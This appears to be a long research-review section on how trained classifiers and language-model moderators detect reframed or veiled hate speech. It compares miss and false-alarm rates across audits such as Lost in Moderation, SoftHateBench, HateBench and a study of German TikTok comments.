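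## How trained classifiers do when frames and group terms change

Trained moderation classifiers catch most openly abusive posts but miss much of the hostility in other posts. In tests from 2024, Google's Perspective service missed 21% of the hateful items in a set of mostly explicit comments and 75% in a set of mostly implicit ones. The usual explanation is that classifiers have learned to rely on group terms and abusive words. Good evidence supports this, although it comes from tests that weren't designed to study frames.

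### How a classifier learns a shortcut

A classifier learns from posts that people have labelled, and some words in those posts often appear with the hateful label. In HateXplain, a widely used set of short posts, Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of sentences containing a neutral term for a marginalised group were labelled as hate speech. A model that raises its score whenever a post contains a group term will usually be right on such data. This is called shortcut learning, because the model relies on a cue that predicts the label in its training data but isn't what makes a post hateful.

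According to the same audit, about 90% of the racist tweets in another well-known dataset came from a single author. A classifier could do well on that data by using that person's style and favourite subjects as cues.

An invented classifier shows how the shortcut affects a reframed post. It starts every post at −2 and adds a weight for each cue it finds. It then turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

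score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−total)

Training increases the weight of cues that are common in hateful posts and rare in others. Suppose an abusive word gets a weight of 2.5, a group term 2.2 and a demand that people leave 0.6. The demand gets a small weight because few training posts contain it, and those that do word it in many ways. The classifier flags posts that score at least 0.5.

| What the post contains | Total | Score |
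|---|---|---|
| Demand, group term and abusive word | 3.3 | 0.96 |
| Demand and abusive word | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Demand and group term | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Demand only | −1.4 | 0.20 |
| Harmless mention of the group | 0.2 | 0.55 |

Every post that contains the demand has the same standpoint, but the score falls from 0.96 to 0.20 when the group term and the abusive word are removed. The calculation doesn't use the reason given for the demand, so a switch from culture to cost would change the score only if it also added or removed a weighted word, as it often would in practice.

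Removing the group term also lowers the classifier's score more when the post is mild. If the post contains an abusive word, the score falls by 0.21 and the classifier still flags the post. Without the abusive word, the score falls by 0.49 and the classifier misses it. Reframed posts are often mild, so detecting them may depend more on the group term than detecting crude posts does.

The same weight explains why classifiers flag harmless posts. In the example, a post that only mentions the group scores 0.55. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that developed Perspective, found this problem in its early tests. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity.

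Modern classifiers are more sophisticated than this one because they use context, so they can learn that a group term means something different in an insult than in a news report. But they are still trained to match the labels, and if a shortcut matches most of them, training does little to make the classifiers learn anything subtler.

Classifiers' reliance on abusive words also causes errors on ordinary posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested classifiers on tweets in several languages and examined the 0.5% with the highest hate scores. On average, 38% of these were profane or aggressive but didn't target a protected group. Fully automated moderation would therefore either remove a lot of permitted content or leave up a substantial share of the hate. The scores were still useful for deciding which posts human reviewers should see first.

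### Five commercial services in 2024

The most detailed evidence on commercial classifiers comes from *Lost in Moderation*, an audit by Hartmann and colleagues. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective. They could see only the returned scores, not the models or their training data.

The evaluation used four datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit hate, but Civil Comments has fairly long comments, about 48 words on average, while HateXplain's posts are much shorter. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) concentrates on stereotypes and implicit hate in real posts. ToxiGen also consists mainly of implicit hate, but a language model generated much of it. The table leaves out HateXplain, on which every service wrongly flagged more than 40% of the harmless posts.

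| Service | Civil Comments: missed / false alarms | SBIC: missed / false alarms | ToxiGen: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% / 7.5% | 25.1% / 12.9% | 51.9% / 7.2% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% / 20.4% | 42.0% / 32.0% | 63.9% / 16.4% |
| Perspective | 20.9% / 3.3% | 55.0% / 21.8% | 75.4% / 1.2% |
| Google | 1.8% / 58.4% | 22.4% / 50.3% | 35.5% / 39.1% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% / 17.1% | 53.4% / 9.0% | omitted |

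OpenAI's two error rates on ToxiGen imply an accuracy of about 81% on a dataset with equal numbers of hateful and harmless items, which contradicts the 70.3% accuracy reported in the audit.

Every service missed more of the implicit hate than of the explicit comments. Amazon's miss rate on ToxiGen was more than six times its rate on Civil Comments. Google's miss rate on Civil Comments was only 1.8%, but its service also flagged 58.4% of the harmless comments. On ToxiGen items about Jewish people, it classified 385 of 400 as toxic, although only 200 were.

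Missing cues can't explain the whole gap between Civil Comments and ToxiGen, because the datasets differ in more than whether their hate is explicit. Longer texts seemed to help all the services. Perspective may also have an advantage on Civil Comments because its developer, Jigsaw, published the dataset. ToxiGen's machine-written text could be unusual in ways that confuse a classifier, but this can't be the only cause, because miss rates also rose on the real posts in SBIC.

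Thresholds explain another part of the gap. Hartmann and colleagues also calculated the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%. Perspective's AUC was 97.2% on Civil Comments and 82.9% on ToxiGen. It missed three-quarters of the hateful ToxiGen items but still usually scored hateful items above harmless ones, so its threshold was too high for this material. But the threshold doesn't affect AUC, so it can't explain why Perspective's AUC fell, or why Amazon's fell even further, from 97.4% to 79.2%.

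Some of the apparent misses may also be labelling errors. The researchers examined 1,086 missed items from ToxiGen and HateXplain by hand, and they disagreed with the hateful label or were unsure in 19% to 30% of cases, depending on the service. The true miss rates on the implicit material are therefore probably somewhat lower than the published ones, though still high.

The audit covered eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people. Refugees and migrants were not a separate category, so the audit gives no miss rate for the people that most of the reframed campaigns described earlier targeted.

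### Swapping and masking group terms

To see how much a group term matters, Hartmann and colleagues changed it and left the rest of the sentence alone. They paired 34 neutral terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant groups and calculated:

difference = score with the dominant group's term − score with the marginalised group's term

A negative result means the service gave the marginalised group's version the higher hate score. The test used 25,738 pairs of simple template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain.

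Most terms for marginalised groups raised the score, though often only slightly. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised it on every service. "Gay" raised it by an average of 0.24, enough to move a harmless sentence's score from 0.35 to 0.59. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

Swapping group terms changed scores more in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, as expected from the arithmetic of the invented classifier. The other words in a hateful sentence already push the score close to its maximum, so the group term can add little. Amazon's service, for example, gave clearly higher scores to harmless sentences with Muslim or Jewish terms, but this bias disappeared in hateful sentences.

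Terms for Latino people mostly lowered the score compared with the term for white people. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few hateful examples about Latino and Asian people, which would also help explain why several services missed more hate against them. If so, naming the target helps a classifier only when its training data contained enough hateful examples about that target. A classifier trained before 2022 may have had few such examples about Ukrainians, so it could miss a hateful post that names them in every line because the group term has little weight.

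Every version in the swap test still names a group, so the test can't show how far the score would fall if "[group]" became "the new arrivals".

Another experiment used Shapley values to examine which words contributed to the errors. A word's Shapley value is the average change in a post's score when that word is restored after different combinations of words have been hidden. Calculating these values takes so many queries that the researchers did it only for posts the services had misclassified, and even then they needed more than a million.

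Group terms made up 26 of the 50 words (or clusters of similar words) that contributed most to Google's false alarms on ToxiGen. Words merely associated with a group, such as "Israeli", also raised scores. In the posts that the services missed, positive words such as "brave" and "health" lowered the score. This could make soft hate harder to detect, since it appeals to values such as safety and fairness, but the experiment didn't test such arguments.

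Words linked to particular frames may also affect classifiers' scores. "Tax" was among the five words that contributed most to Google's false alarms on HateXplain. Shen and colleagues replaced words one at a time in HateBench, their set of machine-written texts, and measured how much the scores changed. Group terms were prominent among the most influential words, but those words also included "burden", "waste" and "criminals" for Perspective and "deported" for OpenAI's classifier.

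These words suggest that classifiers can recognise some of the stock phrases of the cost and crime frames, but it isn't clear how useful that is. The lists rank words by how much they affect a score, whether they raise or lower it. A machine-written text that calls people a burden is also much cruder than a long argument about a town's budget.

The hand-checked misses give a rough idea of how often services miss hate because a group term is absent. The researchers attributed 19% to 28% of each service's misses to implicit hate and 8% to 15% to a paraphrased name for the target. The second category includes more than posts that name nobody, because it also covers unfamiliar names and slurs that a service didn't recognise. The categories are also partly a matter of judgement, and agreement was 0.59 on the items that two researchers coded separately.

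The evidence that group terms cause false alarms is stronger than the evidence that their absence causes misses. The swap test changed the terms and measured the effect on the score. For the misses, the audit relies on comparisons between datasets and on the researchers' reading of individual posts.

### What has happened to the services since

The audit repeated its dataset comparison and swap test in the summer of 2024 and got consistent results. Since then, at least three of the five services have changed or are closing.

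Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to use Perspective to score new reframed posts. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* comes with saved Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers can still study Perspective's errors on those texts.

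While Perspective was running, Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a way to stay on an older version. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number classified as toxic fell by 49%. A tester who scored the culture versions of some posts before such an update and the fraud versions after it could easily have mistaken the update's effect for an effect of the frame. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its published documentation didn't mention. The conclusion of a long argument about public spending may therefore not have affected its score.

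Microsoft deprecated the audited service, Azure Content Moderator, in February 2024, just before the tests began, and will retire it on 15 March 2027. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the old service made a yes-or-no decision for each type of content, and its classifiers worked only in English. Its replacement, Azure AI Content Safety, has a separate category for hate, rates severity at several levels and supports other languages. These changes are substantial, but they don't show whether the new service catches more implicit hate.

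OpenAI has replaced its text-moderation model with omni-moderation. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, a replication of Shen and colleagues' study, reports an F1 of 0.838 for both models on the same machine-written texts. The new model was no better at this ordinary task, though that doesn't rule out an improvement on reframed posts.

### Fear speech in Indian WhatsApp groups

An older study came closer to testing a change in the grounds for hostility. *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (Saha, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) examined fear speech, which aims to make readers afraid of an ethnic or religious group, in this case Muslims. The messages were sent between August 2018 and August 2019 in more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about Indian politics. Some recalled violence from centuries ago or presented a Muslim tradition as harmful, while others predicted that Muslims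 would take over the country.

The researchers selected messages that contained a word for Muslims and had people label about 27,000 of them. They found 7,845 that contained fear speech. Perspective gave these an average toxicity score of 0.48, compared with 0.57 for hate speech.

Saha and colleagues attribute the lower scores of fear speech to wording, since most of it lacks the derogatory words that hate speech usually contains. Missing group terms can't explain the scores, because every fear speech message had one. The study is therefore evidence that a hostile post can name its target repeatedly and still score lower than hate speech.

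However, a low score from Perspective isn't necessarily a mistake. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and likely to make others leave the conversation. A polite warning that Muslims are taking over might not make anyone leave a like-minded political group. Platforms that use a toxicity score to enforce a hate speech policy are using it for something other than what it was designed to measure.

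The difference of 0.09 is also hard to convert into a miss rate, because the averages don't show how many posts in either set would pass a given threshold. The scores in two sets with these averages could overlap almost completely. The hateful and fearful posts also differed in their claims and styles, so the two sets were not matched.

The researchers also tested an existing list of hateful Indian terms and an existing hate speech model on the labelled messages. The list had a macro-F1 score of 0.53 and the model 0.49, while flipping a coin would score about 0.48 on this mix of messages. The tools did poorly partly because they were designed to find hate speech, and a message can be hateful without being fear speech. But the state-of-the-art language models that the researchers built specifically to find fear speech didn't do well either, so the difficulty wasn't only a lack of suitable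 training examples.

*From Emotion to Expression* (2026), a survey of definitions and datasets, cites later research which found that fear speech was widespread and growing on social media, and often reached more people than hate speech. The survey also found that the available datasets cover aspects of fear very unevenly. They come mostly from computer science, with little input from social scientists, which may limit how well a classifier trained on them would recognise fears about crime, money or cultural change.

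### Toxicity by topic in US immigration posts

Researchers cannot simply compare toxicity scores across topics in ordinary traffic, although *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (Joh, Li and Hemsley, 2025) provides data for such a comparison. The paper covers about 4.65 million English posts about US immigration, published on X between April and October 2023 and grouped by software into 157 detailed topics.

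A small language model, Google's Gemma 3, rated the toxicity of each post, and the researchers converted its ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. On a separate test set, its ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings. Because the scores come from an LLM judge, they aren't direct evidence about trained classifiers.

| Topic, as labelled in the study | Average toxicity | Posts |
|---|---|---|
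| Immigration and crime association | 83.0 | 7,897 |
| Trump's anti-immigrant rhetoric | 77.6 | 1,952 |
| Anti-Muslim immigration sentiment | 69.0 | 25,435 |
| Immigration and job competition | 62.7 | 17,645 |
| Immigration and voter fraud | 62.3 | 57,998 |
| Immigration and welfare benefits | 56.2 | 6,321 |
| Immigration and crime rates | 56.0 | 2,563 |
| Immigration and housing crisis | 48.4 | 26,473 |

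The averages can't show that hostile posts about jobs, fraud and welfare are harder to catch than hostile posts about crime, even though they seem to at first. Recall depends only on posts that break a policy, and each topic also contains posts that don't.

The two crime topics illustrate the problem. "Immigration and crime association" averages 83.0, while "Immigration and crime rates", which consists largely of posts citing evidence that immigrants commit less crime, averages 56.0. This gap is larger than the one between "crime association" and "job competition". The high average for the topic on Trump's rhetoric is even more misleading, since it comes largely from people angry at hostile remarks about immigrants.

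Joh and colleagues tried to separate stances by telling their software to consider both a post's subtopic and its view of immigration. This only partly worked. The welfare topic, for example, includes both complaints about the cost of immigrants and arguments about what they contribute.

A topic with a higher average score can have lower recall. Suppose half the posts in a welfare topic are hostile and score 80, while the rest score 30. The average is 55. In a crime topic, 90% of the posts are hostile and score 75, while the rest score 30, so the average is 70.5. With a threshold of 78, a system would catch every hostile post about welfare and none of those about crime.

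In these figures, a hostile post about housing appears among much calmer posts than one that links immigrants to crime. A classifier that relies on abusive words would have fewer cues in the housing posts, and lowering its threshold would probably flag more ordinary argument. Even this conclusion is limited, because the search collected only posts containing a word such as "immigrant", "migration" or "refugee". It missed posts about "the new arrivals" that used none of those words.

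### HateBench and its replication

HateBench did not study frames, but it shows how unstable a classifier's results can be. Shen and colleagues tested their detectors on the 7,838 machine-written texts and on comments people had posted on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* later repeated both tests. The table gives F1 scores for two widely used detectors and two versions of OpenAI's detector.

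| Detector | Machine-written: original / replication | Human-written: original / replication |
|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 / 0.844 | 0.742 / 0.663 |
| OpenAI text-moderation | 0.852 / 0.838 | 0.632 / not reported |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | not tested / 0.838 | not tested / 0.520 |
| Perspective | 0.821 / 0.819 | 0.679 / 0.484 |

The results on machine-written text held up well. The detectors did worse on human-written comments in both studies, and much worse in the replication. A platform that tests its classifier only on machine-written reframings could therefore overestimate how well it would handle real posts.

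The choice of threshold may explain some of the difference between the studies. The original paper didn't publish its thresholds, so the replication used the value that gave each detector its highest F1. With Perspective and OpenAI's newer model, a small change in the threshold changed the results considerably. This suggests that many texts had middling scores, as reframed posts are also likely to have.

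At the replication's thresholds, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its flags were right. Many of the harmless texts simply contained the word "gay", and in one the writer said they were glad to be gay. The problem did not appear when the researchers reran the test on the original study's results, so they concluded that their own thresholds must have caused it. How much the shortcut affects the results can thus depend on the threshold.

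Perspective's F1 on human-written comments also varied with the target, from 0.847 for bisexual people to 0.619 for migrant workers. The low score is a reason to be cautious about using such a tool on posts about immigration, though it doesn't show whether the frames, the group terms or something else made those comments harder to classify. Shen and colleagues couldn't measure performance on human-written hate against refugees because the dataset contained none.

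The replication used an OpenAI model to label its newly generated texts, and OpenAI's moderation model scored best on every measure. The researchers think this probably reflects the connection between the two models, so the result is weak evidence that OpenAI's classifier is the best of the group.

### Changing only the frame

None of these studies changed only the frame while keeping the target, the group term and the hostile conclusion the same. The table shows what changed in each comparison.

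| Comparison | What changed | Was there a group term? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit, across datasets | source, length, wording and labels | in some posts |
| Audit, swap test | the group named | yes, in every version |
| WhatsApp messages | claims and wording | yes, in all the fear speech |
| US immigration topics | subject, stance and wording | usually, because of the search terms |
| HateBench | author, target and wording | the prompts named a group |

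SoftHateBench comes closer to the reasoned arguments that reframed campaigns use. Su and colleagues found that many systems able to catch explicit hate failed on it. But turning a crude statement into a reasoned argument changes its style as well as its justification.

The existing results support two predictions about what happens when the frame changes. If a classifier relies mainly on group terms, a post that keeps "[group]" should score about the same whether the complaint is about culture or fraud. The swap test makes this plausible for groups that appear often in hateful training data. If a classifier has also learned the vocabulary of particular frames, its score should change with the frame even when the group term stays. Words such as "burden" and "criminals" in Perspective's list suggest this second pattern, in which a fraud argument with none of the familiar words might score lower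 than a complaint about crime. Both predictions could be true of the same classifier for different groups, so a test on posts about Muslims wouldn't show which one holds for posts about Ukrainians.

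## How language models do as moderators and judges

Large language models catch much more disguised hostility than trained classifiers. They still miss a lot of it, and some also flag criticism that most people would leave up. On a 2026 test set of hostile arguments without abusive wording, six general-purpose models caught an average of 61%, compared with 17% for three trained classifiers. GPT-5.2 flagged 82% of German comments about border control as anti-immigrant, while people flagged 33%.

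### Target, argument and policy

Suppose a post complains that new arrivals are using up the town's housing money and that the town must look after its own people. A trained classifier scores the post without having to work out what it means. An LLM moderator can work out whom the post is about, follow its argument to a conclusion and check that conclusion against a written policy, but it can make mistakes at each step.

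The model may need the thread or the account's earlier posts to identify the target. Without them, it may find no target or the wrong one.

The model has to infer the conclusion that the post leaves out. It may find nothing wrong if it assesses only the written sentences, because each one is polite and possibly true. But if it infers too readily, it may mistake a complaint about a budget for a demand for expulsion.

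When applying a policy, a model that relies on the general idea of hate it learned in training may treat a demand to exclude refugees like a demand to exclude a nationality. This can happen even if its instructions contain Meta's rules, which forbid only the second demand.

These errors add up. If a model got each of the three steps right 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only 73% of the time. The final verdict rarely shows which step failed.

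### The argument model in SoftHateBench

SoftHateBench mainly tests the middle step. It contains 4,745 soft-hate arguments against 28 target groups in seven domains: race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, nationality or region, socio-economic class and politics. Each argument keeps the conclusion of a real hateful post but supports it with reasons instead of abuse.

Su and colleagues describe these arguments with a theory called the Argumentum Model of Topics, which separates what a text states from what its readers infer. The table adapts their example.

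| Part of the argument | Stated in the post? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared value | yes | anything that increases crime harms the community |
| Claim about the group | yes | [group] increase crime in the town |
| Premise | no | [group] harm the community |
| Rule | no | whatever causes harm should be controlled |
| Standpoint | no | [group] should be expelled |

The reader makes two inferences:

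shared value + claim → premise

premise + rule → standpoint

Both inferences hold only by default, so new information can overturn them. Crime figures might refute the claim about [group], and a reader who accepts the claim could still think that crime calls for better policing, not expulsion. But the poster never states the rule or the standpoint, so nobody has to defend them. The shared value is also hard to object to, which makes the argument sound like common sense.

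The same model describes frame substitution more exactly. To move from crime to cost, a campaign replaces the shared value with one about spending public money on residents, and the claim with one about [group] using up that money. The premise that [group] harm the town stays the same, as do the rule and the standpoint. A moderator that could reliably reconstruct the premise would have a good chance of catching both versions. SoftHateBench doesn't test this directly, because it never presents the same standpoint in a series of frames. Its versions of each argument differ in how openly they express the hostility.

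### Results from explicit to veiled hostility

The benchmark has four tiers of 4,745 items each, for a total of 18,980. The first tier contains the original hateful posts, and the second contains the soft-hate arguments, which name the group. The third replaces the name with an indirect reference. The fourth rewrites the argument as a more natural social media post that doesn't name the group and veils its hostility.

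The table shows the percentage of items that each system classified as hateful. This is like recall, except that Su and colleagues count every item as hateful whether or not a particular platform would forbid it. The average for general models combines the two groups of language models that they report separately.

| System | Original posts | Soft hate | Group vague | Hostility vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
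| Trained classifiers (average of 3) | 57.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| General language models (average of 6) | 89.8 | 61.0 | 41.3 | 30.1 |
| Safety models (average of 3) | 70.4 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5-mini (general) | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B (general) | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (general) | 78.7 | 48.9 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B (safety) | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |
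| LlamaGuard3-1B (safety) | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |

Every system caught fewer of the soft-hate arguments than of the original posts. The trained classifiers did worst, although one that caught only 25% of even the original posts lowers their average. The general models' detection rate fell to about two-thirds of its original level when the abuse was removed, and to about a third when the hostility became vague.

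Safety models, which are language models that companies have trained specifically to detect harmful content, did worse than general ones, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The general models received a short instruction that explicitly mentioned advocacy of exclusion, while the safety models worked in their standard form. The three safety models were also small, and their low scores may partly reflect rules that don't cover soft hate.

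Reasoning before answering didn't always help either. GPT-OSS-20B, which often reasons before it gives a verdict, did worse in all four tiers than the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. Newer and larger models could do considerably better than any of these.

Only the reference to the group changes between the second tier and the third, and the general models' average fell by about 20 percentage points. This is more direct evidence of the effect of removing a group term than the swap tests on commercial classifiers, which always replaced one group's name with another's. Qwen3Guard-4B instead rose from 27.7% to 70.8%. Su and colleagues think it is unusually sensitive to coded references. These figures can't rule out that it also flags such references in harmless posts.

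Detection also varied by target. The hardest domains were politics and socio-economic class, where hostility often resembles an ordinary policy proposal. GPT-5-mini detected 84.7% of the soft-hate arguments about gay and lesbian people and 64.4% of those about the working class, but only 20.0% of those about elites. The low figure for elites may not be a failure, since few hate-speech policies protect people for being rich or powerful. Su and colleagues mention migration as a possible domain, but they report results for nationality or region instead and give no separate score for migrants or refugees.

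### How many of the items are really hateful?

Three trained annotators checked 500 of the arguments in all three soft tiers. They judged whether a reader could infer a hostile standpoint without slurs or threats, whether the hidden argument made sense, and whether they could identify the target. The first three rows of the table give the percentage of items that passed each check by majority vote.

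| | Soft hate | Group vague | Hostility vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid soft hate | 85.0 | 76.0 | 64.0 |
| Coherent argument | 81.0 | 78.8 | 73.0 |
| Identifiable target | 99.8 | 75.6 | 68.0 |
| Average detection by all 12 systems | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |
| Highest possible detection among valid items | 51 | 43 | 33 |

More than a third of the items in the vaguest tier failed the validity check, so a moderator may have been right to leave those up. The last row allows for this by assuming that every item a system flagged was valid, so the true detection rate can't be higher if the 500 arguments are typical. Even then, the average system missed about half of the valid soft hate in the second tier and two-thirds in the fourth, so doubtful labels explain some of the drop but far from all of it.

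They also change the comparison between tiers. GPT-5-mini's best possible rate among valid items is 83% for soft hate, 65% when the group is vague and 78% when the hostility is vague. For this model, the loss of the group's name may have mattered more than the veiled tone. People also struggled with the missing names, identifying the target in nearly every item of the second tier but in only about three-quarters of the third.

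The choice of items probably exaggerates the drop as well, because Su and colleagues selected original posts that most of a panel of existing detectors recognised, while the soft versions had to pass an automated check for overt hate.

A language model wrote all the soft-hate items, so machine style is another possible cause of the drop. But the style is realistic enough that annotators shown a mix of 155 of these items and 155 real soft-hate posts from X identified only 57.1% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

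As in the HateBench studies, machine-written text isn't necessarily harder for moderators. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, found that moderation models from OpenAI and Meta had an average F1 of 0.92 on a machine-written hate test, but 0.77 and 0.74 on a collection of human-labelled posts. Those human labels are an uncertain standard, however, because the collection treats offensive language in general as unsafe, and one post labelled unsafe is a remark about eating yellow snow as a child.

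### Supplying the hidden steps

A model might miss soft hate either because it doesn't recognise the conclusion as hateful or because it never reaches the conclusion. Su and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by giving three small models the missing parts of the argument. Each model first received only the text, then the text with the premise, then the text with the premise and the rule.

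Detection rose for all three models, and it rose most in the vaguest tier. Qwen3-4B caught 23.0% of those items from the text alone, 92.4% when given the premise, and 94.2% when also given the rule. Su and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise hate but fail to reconstruct the steps that lead to it.

The first part of that conclusion is convincing, but the second is less certain because the premise is a hostile statement about [group]. A model given the premise could flag that sentence without inferring anything. In the vaguest tier, the premise also names the group, so it supplies two missing cues at once. The rule, which completes the reasoning that leads to the standpoint, added only 1.8 percentage points.

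A better test would also add the same kind of premise to permitted arguments. If the model then flagged an ordinary complaint about housing costs because of the hostile premise, the gain in detection would be little evidence that the model can follow an argument.

SoftHateBench lacks permitted arguments of this kind, so its main results measure only how often models miss hateful content. For a separate comparison, Su and colleagues wrote non-hateful arguments by reversing the standpoint, so that a call to restrict [group] became a call to welcome or protect them. People agreed with the intended labels on 85.7% of a balanced sample. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on hateful and non-hateful items together was 72.6%, compared with 95.1% on HateCheck. On the same combined items, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 62.3% and GPT-OSS scored 55.1%.

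Those reversed arguments are useful controls, but a moderator is more likely to remove other posts by mistake. A plea to protect [group] has a completely different attitude from a hostile post. A complaint that [group]'s housing costs too much is much closer to one, and a platform may have to allow it. A system could do well at telling hostile posts from reversed arguments by flagging every negative remark about a group.

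### Criticism that looks like hostility

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* compared model and human labels on 5,000 German TikTok comments posted under videos by six political parties. When asked for one overall judgement, GPT-5.2 tended to label comments anti-immigrant if they combined words about immigration with a negative tone, even when the target was a politician or a policy. Asking separately about the subject and the attitude reduced the problem.

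The table shows the results with the two separate questions. The study reports how often people and models flagged comments on each topic, and how often their labels agreed. GPT-5.2's recall and false alarm rate are calculated from those figures, with the human labels treated as correct.

| Topic | Comments | Flagged by people | Flagged by GPT-5.2 | Flagged by Qwen3.5 | GPT-5.2 recall | GPT-5.2 false alarm rate |
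|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare and economic competition | 293 | 33% | 34% | 49% | 64% | 19% |
| Ukraine and Ukrainians | 168 | 64% | 61% | 69% | 77% | 32% |
| Violent crime and public safety | 66 | 44% | 48% | 68% | 66% | 35% |
| Border control | 51 | 33% | 82% | 88% | 100% | 74% |
| Islam | 38 | 66% | 63% | 92% | 60% | 69% |

These are among the few results for a recent model that come close to a comparison of frames. GPT-5.2's recall was almost the same on comments about welfare as on comments about crime, so the results don't support the idea that it misses hostility about money more often. Its false alarm rates differ much more. However, the comments aren't matched, and there are too few about Islam and border control for precise estimates.

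Testers who compare only overall flag rates can also miss many errors. People and GPT-5.2 flagged nearly the same share of comments about Islam, but they agreed on only half of the individual comments.

Border control is different because every version of the models flagged far too much. When GPT-5.2 made a single overall judgement, it wrongly flagged one comment asking who had caused the events of 2015 and another saying that the border had been protected before. The guidelines may be part of the reason, since they list demands for stricter borders among the signs of a negative portrayal, and a model may have applied that phrase more literally than people did. But neither comment demands stricter borders, so this can't be the whole explanation.

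The human labels are too inconsistent for every disagreement with them to count as the model's mistake. Among comments that several people labelled, two annotators agreed 73% of the time on welfare, 61% on border control and 56% on violent crime. The category is also broader than most hate policies, since it includes blaming immigrants for economic problems. A model with perfect recall on this task would remove many posts that Meta allows.

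Similar mistakes occur with other groups. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, tested eight open models on 11,315 posts from X, 17% of which were antisemitic under the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition. The models labelled some posts antisemitic only because they contained a stereotype or an offensive word. They misclassified quotations, news reports and neutral or critical opinions, and flagged a typing error that resembled a slur. Two versions of Google's Gemma caught most antisemitic posts but also raised many false alarms. Patel and colleagues also cite 2024 research that found language models can be over-sensitive to implicit hate and can have stated confidence that doesn't match their accuracy.

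A model that flagged every complaint naming [group] would have perfect recall in every frame that kept the name. This is another reason to include permitted content as controls in a frame test.

### Seven systems, the same sentences

Moderation systems also disagree about text far cruder than soft hate. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million English sentences. Four were general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The other three were dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and Google's Perspective.

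The researchers built the sentences from templates. Each of the 958,500 hostile sentences began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added one of about 55 hateful phrases. Most also ended with a call to action, from mild to violent. Every group appeared with the same phrases, so the rest of the wording couldn't explain a difference between groups. The researchers also used positive and neutral sentences to test for false alarms.

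Average scores on the hostile sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service, with GPT-4o at 0.569 and Mistral Large at 0.797. The gap between systems was wider for "woke people" (0.417 to 0.943) than for Christians (0.588 to 0.970). The seven systems' scores had a standard deviation above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups.

Average scores don't show how often the systems disagreed on whether a sentence was hateful, because each system has its own scale. Fasching and Lelkes therefore estimated the score at which each one began to call sentences hateful. This threshold seemed to be 0.40 for OpenAI's service and 0.629 for Mistral's, so at a score of 0.5, OpenAI's would flag a sentence and Mistral's would not. For the general language models, the threshold also depended on the group a sentence was about. Mistral Large called sentences about Christians hateful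 from a score of around 0.4, but sentences about Asians only from about 0.5.

Hostile sentences about migration groups scored 0.686 on average across all systems, lower than those about race (0.786) or sexual orientation (0.822) but higher than those about political ideology (0.557). The systems might protect migrants less than racial groups, but the difference could also come from the lists of groups, which included slurs as well as neutral terms. A list with more or harsher slurs would have a higher average even if the systems protected all groups equally.

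The systems also disagreed about positive sentences. Most gave those without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's moderation service and Perspective averaged around 0.1. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about white nationalists, while OpenAI's gave them about 0.02. Mistral's scores seem to have depended on the group's name, and OpenAI's on what the sentences said about the group. A platform might reasonably want to remove praise for white nationalists, but a system that flags it because of the group's name would probably also react to the names of other groups.

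The language models received no definition of hate speech, so part of the disagreement may come from different definitions. The templates also can't reproduce coded language or an extended argument, and all seven systems date from 2024 or earlier. But the six general models in SoftHateBench received the same instructions, and their detection of soft hate still ranged from 35.7% to 73.5%. Results from one LLM moderator therefore don't reliably predict how another will handle a change of frame.

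### Models that read a policy

Giving every model the same written policy should reduce these disagreements, and some newer systems are designed to work this way. *CoPE* compares its own small policy-reading model with GPT-4o. On an internal hate speech test set, the small model had 93% recall and 89% precision, while GPT-4o had 78% recall and 97% precision. On an outside test, both had an F1 of 84%, but the small model again raised more false alarms, while GPT-4o would leave up nearly twice as much hate speech under the same policy.

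These tests cover hate speech in general, so they don't show how well either model would handle a polite argument about cost, or whether GPT-4o's extra misses were reframed posts.

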